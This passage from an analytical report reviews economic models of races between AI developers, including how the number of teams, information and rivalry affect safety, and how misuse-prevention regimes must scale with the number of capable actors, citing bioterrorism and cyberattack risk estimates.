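In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Without knowledge of capabilities, all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

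Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. That has probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

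*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*, and 0 otherwise.

With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 80% for five and 90% for ten. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less reason to expect its own carelessness to matter. A team with nine equal rivals wins, and so faces the consequences of its lower safety, only one time in ten, but it gains as much from cutting a corner as it would with a single rival.

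Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product. Ten teams with *e* = 0.5 are exactly as dangerous as five teams with *e* = 1, so in this case halving enmity offsets doubling the number of teams.

### What the teams know about each other

The results change if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if *x* is at least as large as the denominator. Only weak teams take risks, because a strong team expects to win without them. The risk of disaster is

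1 − *μn* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when *μ* is less than *en* − *e* + 1, and

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the two best teams matters. Call it Δ. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*. With *e* = 0.5, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and a leader who is 0.5 ahead can afford to be completely safe. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is

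1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is less than *e*, and

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise.

The table applies these formulas to teams with moderate enmity, *e* = 0.5.

| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
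| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In one case, where teams know only their own capability and *μ* = 5, the risk of disaster with five teams is less than half the risk with two. A disaster in this case requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak. With two teams, a team is weak if its capability is below 1.5, and the chance that both are weak is 9%. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, because stiffer competition makes more teams willing to cut corners, but the chance that all five are weak is still only 8%. The best of five weak teams also tends to be stronger, and so more careful, than the better of two. On average, a weak winner causes a disaster one time in three with two teams and one time in six with five.

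The benefit doesn't last as more teams join. On the same formula the risk is lowest with four teams, at 1.25%, and by ten teams it has risen to 17%, because with that many competitors every team is weak enough to take some risk. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams is generally the most helpful way to change their number. They would divide teams only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could be kept from learning one another's capabilities. (Whether a single merged project would be safe in other respects is a separate matter.)

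They also found, to their surprise, that a race is safest when the teams have the least information. The risk in the top row of the table is never higher than in the other rows. If that result held for real AI companies, it would be awkward for regulators, who mostly want companies to disclose more. But it depends on some strong assumptions about how a race is won.

### One winner and one chance of disaster

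In this model, a team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager instead assume that a lead improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead gives a larger probability of victory, and they find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most conditions.

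Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities. Two teams that learn they are far apart will compete less, since cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. If they learn that they are close, they may abandon precautions to get ahead. In highly decisive races, the harm from close contests outweighs the benefit of reduced competition, so public capabilities increase risk, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In less decisive races, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs the harm, so it is safer for capabilities to be public.

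This two-team model does not show what a third team would do. But it drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which matters for larger races. The more the loser's precautions affect the risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each team bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and hopes to benefit from the other's care.

The assumption of a single dangerous system is especially doubtful for AI. Several companies already run highly capable models, and a company that finishes second usually releases its model anyway. Suppose five teams each launch a system that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%, compared with 10% if only the winner launches. Adding teams could therefore raise the overall risk even if it made each team slightly more careful.

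Being first may also be less valuable than in the model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies sometimes delay to learn from a rival's experience, so too few may enter. When being first brings a large advantage, companies deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. The leading AI companies' technologies are fairly similar, which suggests that early deployment is the more relevant danger for them.

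### Does another competitor make things worse?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which the worst number of competitors is two. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger, which improves its chance of winning a prize, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk to all players depends on the least cautious one, whether or not it wins.

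This last feature reverses the effect of adding rivals. In the race to build the first AI, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so each team worries about it less as rivals are added. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the others' limits bears the full added risk however many rivals it has. The benefit of loosening restrictions also shrinks as rivals are added, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

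Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions. Let *π* be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and let *α* measure how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. The probability of catastrophe is then

1 / (1 + (*n*²/(*n* − 1)) × (1 + *π*/*n*)/(*απ*))

The next table compares this result, for *π* = 0.1 and *α* = 30, with two models in which the risk rises with the number of teams. With *α* = 30, a technology that is 10% stronger has about 17 times the odds of beating a given rival. The first column uses the no-information formula with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1. The second comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), where companies choose how fast to develop rather than how much to restrict their products.

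| Teams | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 32% |

The values in these columns depend on illustrative inputs from the models or on assumptions in the calculation above, so they aren't estimates of real danger. Whether each column rises or falls is more informative, because that follows from how each model treats a careless competitor.

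Polborn's reassuring result has two weaknesses. First, his formula gives only the lowest equilibrium risk. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because once one player abandons all restraint, being careful lowers the others' chances of winning without saving anyone. Second, if the contest favours the stronger technology enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, even when the loss from a catastrophe would far exceed the value of the prize.

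The other weakness is that Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, whereas some real competitors will want victory more than others. Polborn allows for this and finds that the keenest player alone determines the result, because the others match whatever level of risk that player chooses. Adding competitors reduces the risk only if none of them is keener than the keenest existing player. In his example, going from two players to five cuts the risk from 42% to 32%, but if one of the three newcomers values winning twice as much as anyone else, the risk rises to 48%. A larger group is more likely to include such a player. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the decisive player is the one most eager to win, not the one with the most optimistic estimate.

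Polborn reached a different conclusion the following year. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies dividing limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

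The two papers differ mainly in what a team gives up to be safe. In Polborn's earlier model, caution uses no money or computing power and only makes the product weaker. In the joint paper, money spent on safety can't be spent on winning the race. The joint paper probably describes AI companies better, since their safety researchers and product teams compete for the same chips. It is therefore reasonable to expect more teams near the front to raise the risk, though Polborn's earlier model shows that adding competitors doesn't always do so.

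Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each company, but they keep racing. Dziuda explains that a company that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This may explain why some executives warn publicly about the dangers of a technology they are spending billions to build, although an executive who simply expected to profit might do the same.

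The critical number also matters for chip controls. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at that number. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few companies, extra resources can make the race safer by letting each devote some to safety as well as speed. A government that limited the computing power of three leading developers might therefore slow them down but make the outcome more dangerous. Dziuda says it could work better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, or to publicly fund a project that puts safety ahead of speed.

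### Can one company slow down alone?

Gan's model shows in more detail what a company gives up by slowing. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Moving slowly gives safety research more time to catch up, but it also makes a rival more likely to win the largest prize.

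Imagine a company deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. It will do so if the delay reduces the danger by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction the company's hurdle. When *n* equal companies race, the hurdle is

*nδ* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*

Here *δ* is the monthly rate at which the company discounts later profits, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves its odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term has a factor of *n* because each company counts only its own share of the harm its speed does to everyone. The second term is the incentive to take the prize from rivals. With three companies, *δ* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A rule binding all three would lower the hurdle to 0.25% a month, because nobody's odds of winning change if everyone slows together.

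In Gan's calculation, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the probability would still fall to 47%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the value of a head start until three companies would choose to race at that pace. His model therefore can't be used to judge how likely such a race is, only how much of its speed would come from competition if it happened. Even that result depends on the order in which he changes the model. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates about 91% of the extra risk, but the contest's share falls to 39% if he first makes each company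 bear the full danger of its own research.

The hurdle rises with the number of companies, from 5.0% a month for two to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. With four, the race reaches the model's limit, and the companies put all the computing power that isn't reserved for safety into capability research. Gan's basic calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, so it leaves out the effect of having a larger number of dangerous systems. When he instead fixes the danger per company, each one may move more slowly as the field grows, but the total risk still rises from one company to five in every case he tries.

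If one company slows down by itself, for example to keep a pledge of restraint, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how many there are. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company in an equal race leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times what each company keeps whether it wins or not, where *n* is the number of companies. With two companies, this is always true. The prize must be worth more than 3 times that amount with three companies, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

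Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect competitors to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. Gan finds that even if they are right, one company's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint imposed on all companies, because rivals slow down only part of the way. A voluntary promise by every company would not hold in his model either, because each could gain by speeding up again.

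That conclusion depends partly on Gan's assumption that companies choose a speed once and stick to it. Real companies can watch one another and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

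If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep to the pace of safety research without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint holds because a company that pulled ahead would expose itself to the disaster and lose its rival's cooperation.

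Two equal companies are better off pacing than racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)*G*

where *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster that racing would bring, averaged in a suitable way, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and *G* is how fast both companies' profits would grow if they raced. Suppose profits would grow 4% a year at top speed, and safety research keeps up with a quarter of that speed. Pacing costs 3% a year in growth, so both companies benefit from it once racing would bring a yearly risk of more than about 3%. This is a modest requirement if the companies believe that the risk is real. A company that thinks the risk is one in ten thousand will keep racing, and so its rival probably will too.

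Secrecy makes the restraint harder to sustain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this lag is, the further a cheating company can get before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their analysis choose a safety level only once, so information can only tempt them to cut corners. When companies can respond to each other over months or years, information also lets each check that the others are keeping a bargain. This repeated interaction seems more realistic for AI companies, which compete over successive generations of models.

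Neither this result nor the hopeful one about restraint covers races between three or more companies. The bargain should be harder to sustain in those races, since each company has to watch more rivals and any one of them can end it, but Fudenberg and Koh don't prove this.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leading country could also share some of its discoveries with a rival that agrees to stop pursuing the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain of this kind, modelled on the NPT.

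Paying the rival in money would not work as well. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once the rival can no longer catch up, and the rival, foreseeing this, will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything in advance, the rival can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to return to the race if the leader breaks its word, and this threat gives the leader a reason to comply. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can perfectly observe the other's actions.

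When being first matters a great deal, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and its rival is neither too small nor too large. A rival that is nearly level has too much to gain by racing, and one that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share. The best Chinese open models trail the best American closed ones by several months, which might fall in the workable range, but nobody has measured that range for AI.

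A successful bargain ends a race between two teams, but in a race of five, a deal between two still leaves four racing if the laggard drops out. The leader may also have to give the laggard technology that it would rather keep from the other three. A general agreement would avoid these problems, but it would need a way to handle countries that refuse to sign.

### Pacing the frontier in 2026

The leading AI companies tried to coordinate in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capabilities development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support.

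This shows one advantage of a race with few leaders. A handful of people could state the problem and hear one another's answers quickly, and the published answers suggest that each knows the others see a danger in racing. Such statements could help in the conditions where Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing are possible, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. But a chief executive gives up nothing by supporting a slower pace until the company has to delay a model. An executive who intended to race would therefore also have reason to declare support, in the hope that the others would slow down first.

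Companies might also have a selfish reason to want common rules. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could protect the leading firms and their profits from newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita offers a more sympathetic explanation, according to UChicago Harris: a company may support regulation because rules that bind everyone relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A rule that keeps out new competitors could serve both purposes. It would also keep *n* small, so the public might benefit even if companies wanted the rule for the wrong reasons.

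The agreement that followed was weaker than Amodei's proposal. On September 29th, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In his model, the companies race as fast as before because each still gains just as much by speeding up.

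Audits could still make the race less dangerous if they led companies to do more safety research, but Gan finds that companies would use some of the extra safety to move faster. When he requires them to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the share they spend on capability research rises from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 6% under a common rule on speed.

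All six signatories are American. If the Chinese developers a few months behind them are part of the race, a pact among only the American companies is one-sided restraint and has the weakness Gan describes. If they are not, the American companies could slow down somewhat without losing first place. The case for a pause among a few companies therefore depends heavily on who else is in the race.

In all of these models, the companies' own incentives are unlikely to be enough unless the companies believe the danger to themselves is large. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race can be halted only if competitors bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But the largest disasters would bankrupt a liable company or destroy it along with everybody else, so it would have to pay beforehand, for example through compulsory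 insurance or a deposit.

### Who is in the race

The number of racing teams, *n*, is much smaller than the number of capable actors, *N*, and can change independently of it. A developer counts towards *n* if it could plausibly come first, or if a leader would change its plans for fear that it might. A hospital, a criminal gang and a student who have downloaded the same open-weight model add three to *N* but nothing to *n*, because no company will shorten its safety tests to stay ahead of them.

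Whether a trailing team still matters in a race depends on how much a lead improves the odds of winning. With Gan's figures, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If three companies were level and a fourth were six months behind, the fourth would have about a 17% chance of winning, compared with 25% if it were level, so the leaders could not ignore it. If it were two years behind, its chance would be 5%. These figures depend on the fitted value of a head start. If the first company to automate AI research pulled away from the rest, even a three-month gap could be decisive.

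By this definition, the twelve organisations that had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2025 are too many, because some have since fallen well behind. The three companies in Gan's main case may be too few, because they leave out the Chinese developers a few months behind. A count of four to eight seems reasonable in late 2026, but this range is a judgment rather than a measurement.

Measures that slow a race can also increase the number of actors capable of misuse. Gan finds that if every company published its capability research at once, the race would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No company could get ahead by hurrying, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. But Gan notes that publication would also give the methods to everyone else, including foreign rivals. That would greatly enlarge the group that might misuse them, beyond the handful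 of companies in the race.

Chip controls mainly limit the number of racing teams, *n*, because they affect frontier training far more than the use of older models. They may also raise enmity, *e*, which in the no-information case is as harmful as extra competitors. If controls reduced *n* from six to five but raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.6, the product *en* would stay at 3 and the race would be equally dangerous.

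Racing also makes *N* grow sooner. In Gan's calculation, companies under a common rule would reach the end of the dangerous period more than four years later than companies that race. If open models continued to follow a few months behind, thousands of people would also get the same abilities more than four years later, giving biologists, software companies and governments that time to prepare. A regime that deals only with the many actors who download a model would not gain this time, because the few teams competing to build it first determine when those actors get it.

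## How regime strength must grow with the number of actors

Slower racing would delay the day when thousands of people can run a dangerous model. From then on, the regime has to stop almost every attempt at misuse, and a short calculation gives the fraction it must stop.

### The calculation

Of the *N* capable actors, a share *m* are malicious or reckless, which makes *N* × *m* bad actors. Each of them makes *a* dangerous attempts a year on average, and an attempt that nobody stops succeeds with probability *q*. If the regime stops a fraction *d* of the attempts, the expected number of catastrophes each year is

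*N* × *m* × *a* × *q* × (1 − *d*)

Let *L* be the tolerated risk, the yearly rate of catastrophe that a society is prepared to accept. Setting the expression equal to *L* and solving for *d* gives the weakest regime that is still strong enough:

*d* = 1 − *L* / (*N m a q*)

If *N m a q* is already below *L*, the answer is negative, and by its own standard the society needs no regime.

This model is this report's own, not a published one, and nobody has measured its inputs for AI. The table uses illustrative values. It assumes that 1% of capable actors are bad (*m* = 1%), that each bad actor makes one attempt every ten years (*a* = 0.1), that half of the unstopped attempts succeed (*q* = 0.5), and that society accepts one catastrophe every thousand years (*L* = 0.001).

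| Capable actors | Catastrophes a year with no regime | Strength needed | Attempts the regime may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0% | all of them |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 60% | 2 in 5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.98% | 1 in 5,000 |

Whenever *N* × *m* rises tenfold, the share of attempts that the regime may miss falls tenfold. Raising the share it stops from 99.8% to 99.98%, for example, means eliminating nine tenths of its remaining failures, even though the change looks small as a percentage.

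If 100 actors have a capability today and their number triples every year, the required strength rises from 98% to 99.3% after one year, 99.8% after two, 99.93% after three and 99.975% after four. There would then be 8,100 actors, and a regime that had stayed at 98% would at that point allow about one catastrophe every twelve years.

Halving *m*, *a* or *q* helps as much as halving *N*, so a government can also make up for having more actors by deterring people or protecting their targets. Deterrence affects the two kinds of bad actor differently. If nine in ten are reckless, and lawsuits and lost licences deter 90% of the reckless ones but none of the others, attempts fall by 81%. With 100 actors, the regime then has to stop 89% of the remaining attempts, compared with 98% without deterrence.

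Analysts can easily count the same protection twice. If chip controls keep nine in ten would-be attackers from getting a model, an analyst can record that as fewer capable actors or as a higher *d*, but not both.

The value chosen for *L* is also less strict than it sounds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, gives the standard conversion from hazard to probability. If *H* is the hazard added up over a period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). With *L* at 0.001 a year, *H* is 0.1 over a century and the probability is 9.5%. If the catastrophe kills 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, the society is accepting an average of 1.2 million expected deaths a year. To keep the century's risk near 1%, it would have to set *L* at 0.0001, and the regime could miss only a tenth as many attempts as the table allows.

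### How long a civilization lasts

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a similar calculation to estimate how long a civilization, on Earth or elsewhere, would survive once many of its members could end it. He counts *E* entities that hold the means and gives each a probability *P* per year of using them, by intent or by accident. The probability of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*). His *P* combines *m*, *a*, *q* and the regime's failures.

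Sotos puts today's *E* at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found that more than 1.5 million people were named as authors on articles about genetic techniques in eight years, almost 180,000 of them on five or more. He thinks a few innovations could quickly bring *E* to 10,000. If *P* were then one in ten million, the risk of losing civilization would reach 1% in about ten years. With a million entities, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

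His example with 10,000 entities matches the last row of the table, since *E* × *P* is 0.001, the same as *L*. With the table's inputs, each actor would cause 0.0005 catastrophes a year without a regime. To reduce that to one in ten million, a regime can miss only one attempt in 5,000. The low probability that appears in his paper to be a fact about how people behave could therefore be the result of a regime that stops 99.98% of attempts.

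Sotos also corrects for a growing pool. A civilization that would last *y* years with *E* constant lasts only ln(1 + *ry*)/*r* years when *E* grows at a continuous rate *r*. Growth of 1% a year cuts a median survival of 600 years to about 190. With a hundred actors, a regime that is just adequate on the first day gives a median survival of about 700 years if their number stays constant, but about six years if it triples every year and nobody strengthens the regime. Sotos warns against extrapolating exponential growth over long periods, but six years of tripling only takes the pool from 100 to some 76,000.

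Sotos's model ends with the first use of the technology. He also describes an earlier model by Cooper that continues past that point. Cooper started with ten billion people, growing at 2% a year, and gave each person a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent with 50% mortality. That means about a thousand releases in the first year, yet the civilization took 8,000 years on average to shrink below 4,000 people. This is probably because releases become rarer as the population, and with it the number of possible attackers, shrinks. At about 290,000 people, there is one release every 35 years on average, which is about how long 2% growth takes to replace the half of the population that a release kills.

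### Which actors carry the risk

Sotos gives every entity the same *P*, although a state with a weapons programme poses a very different threat from a graduate student with a grudge. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater biological risk comes from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones.

*Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a series of steps, all of which an actor must complete. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If an attack occurs, one of the few powerful actors is probably responsible. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

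In a hypothetical case, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have an 80% chance. If everyone tries once and there are five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak group and 3.3 for the strong group. With three steps, it is ten for the weak group and five for the strong group. Removing two steps therefore multiplies the weak group's expected successes by 100 and the strong group's by about 1.6. An AI system that handles some of the steps for its user likewise raises *q* by the largest factor for the weak actors, who are the most numerous and previously accounted for few of the expected successes.

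Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one sets the limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, builds on that result. He argues that one step, establishing whether a new agent will spread in the outside world, is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He thinks neither better biotechnology nor AI makes this step easier, because only data from the real environment can settle the question. If he is right, only a well-resourced malicious actor could produce a catastrophic agent, and governments should look for the large footprint of such a programme instead of restricting access for many people.

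Montague's claim amounts to saying that *q* is nearly zero for almost everybody, in which case another million weak actors would add almost nothing to the risk. He presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who on his reading blame the many weak actors for most of the danger. But in their model the weak dominate only when few steps remain. Montague's claim also depends on the agent being new. He concedes that smallpox is an exception, since it is not new but an attacker could plausibly get it only by synthesis, and he expects existing vaccines and knowledge to contain it. Nor does the claim carry over to computer attacks, because someone writing a worm can rent machines much like the intended targets and test it on them.

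*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Montague that attacks have been rare because they are hard, but disagrees about whether they will stay hard. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that most of the future risk comes from groups that would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

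### Estimates for AI

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) gives the most direct estimate for AI. It considers lone attackers, or very small groups, who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Its model includes the number of people at various levels of training, the share at each level who could make a virus, the share whom existing defences would still stop, the number who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic.

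He then estimates the effect of AI systems that coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. The share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza rises from about 1% to 11%, and the number of people who could engineer viruses rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five highly accurate forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

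The pool of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, even though Righetti assumes that AI also makes the less trained groups twice as likely to try. Most of the newcomers are not biologists, and even after this doubling he rates newcomers as much less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. The average *m* × *a* therefore falls as *N* rises, and a formula that holds it constant would overstate the growth in risk.

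His figures also show that the table's 1% could be very misleading for this kind of attack. The table's values imply that one capable actor in a thousand makes an attempt each year, while Righetti's imply roughly one in 20 million. The required strength is still high because his pool of capable actors is so large. If society tolerates one such epidemic in a thousand years, safeguards beyond today's would have to stop about 90% of attempts on his central estimate, 83% on the reviewers' and 99% at the top of his range. Before the AI improvement, they would have to stop 33% on his central estimate, and the reviewers' estimate would require no additional safeguards. Such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on his central estimate, far fewer than Bostrom's 15% of humanity, so a society might reasonably tolerate these epidemics at a higher rate than devastation.

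*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised total risk above a baseline with little or no AI, and no single factor explained the increase. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change one scenario, they differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. *N* and *a* are both quantities, so the experts disagreed most about the part of the formula that matters most for nonproliferation. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

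*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), another study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, separates the chance that an attacker gets access to a model's capabilities from the chance that an attacker with access succeeds. Its experts estimated only the second. That is sensible for judging how dangerous a model is, but a nonproliferation regime mostly controls access, so the estimates don't show how much a regime would achieve.

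*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) examines the safeguards on a single company's AI assistant. It estimates yearly harm from the number of attempts to make a dangerous pathogen, the damage each success would do, and the chance of success, which depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Safeguards work by making each harmful answer take more effort to get. The estimate assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. This may be reasonable for one company over a short period, but if cheaper models elsewhere lead more people to try, the same safeguards will allow more harm.

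Even a few actors can require a strong regime if they make attempts more often. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models states that might secretly seek the bomb. Its baseline is 0.05 attempts a year, and the rate can quadruple once technology favours concealment over detection. With limited AI, the expected number of undetected cases over ten years is about 0.17. In the most extreme scenario it is 1.44, or a 76% probability of at least one. A crash programme to build better detectors lowers the 1.44 to 0.90, still a 59% probability. When the technology for hiding improves that fast, the paper concludes, export controls and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb do more good than detectors. In the formula, this means that reducing *N*, *m* or *a* helps more than raising *d*.

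### How the three routes scale

The formula describes the risk from deliberate harm and recklessness. The probability of harm from honest error also grows almost in proportion to *N* at first, then levels off near certainty. The two kinds of risk differ in what it takes to reduce them.

When a group of well-meaning actors grows from 100 to 10,000, raising their threshold for acting by 50% keeps their joint risk the same, because very large errors are rare. If the number of malicious actors grows a hundredfold, however, a regime must cut the share it fails to stop a hundredfold to keep the risk the same.

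Second opinions are similarly powerful against mistakes. Among 100 actors, the chance that at least one mistakenly pursues an initiative with a true value of −2 is 90%. If each needed the agreement of one equally competent reviewer whose errors were independent, that chance would fall to 5%. But a member of a violent sect won't ask for a review, or will ask somebody who shares his aims.

The risk from racing needs a different calculation, because it comes from what the leading developers do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates two hazards. State hazard is the risk from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates each month the model is there. Step hazard is the risk from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged,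 so it helps only if people use the time to make the systems safer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes in its baseline that unrestrained development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, the same figure Gan uses. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. To bring the probability down to 1%, restraint would have to remove 99.3% of the hazard. With the illustrative inputs, a regime would need to be that strong against about 280 capable actors, but in a race the few leaders alone would require that strength.

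The same model puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only three months at full speed. An agreement that halted everyone halfway would avoid that part. But the first half carries a 29% probability of catastrophe, and state hazard would continue during the halt, though it would fall as safety knowledge grew. In this calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been, and two years would cut it to 13%.

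A wider pool of capable actors can also intensify the AI race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI systems able to assist with AI research are dangerous to spread even if they are useless as weapons, because they let more actors do frontier development and so make a coordinated pause harder. A regime that ignores such models because terrorists don't want them may have more racing teams to deal with.

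### Where the formula misleads

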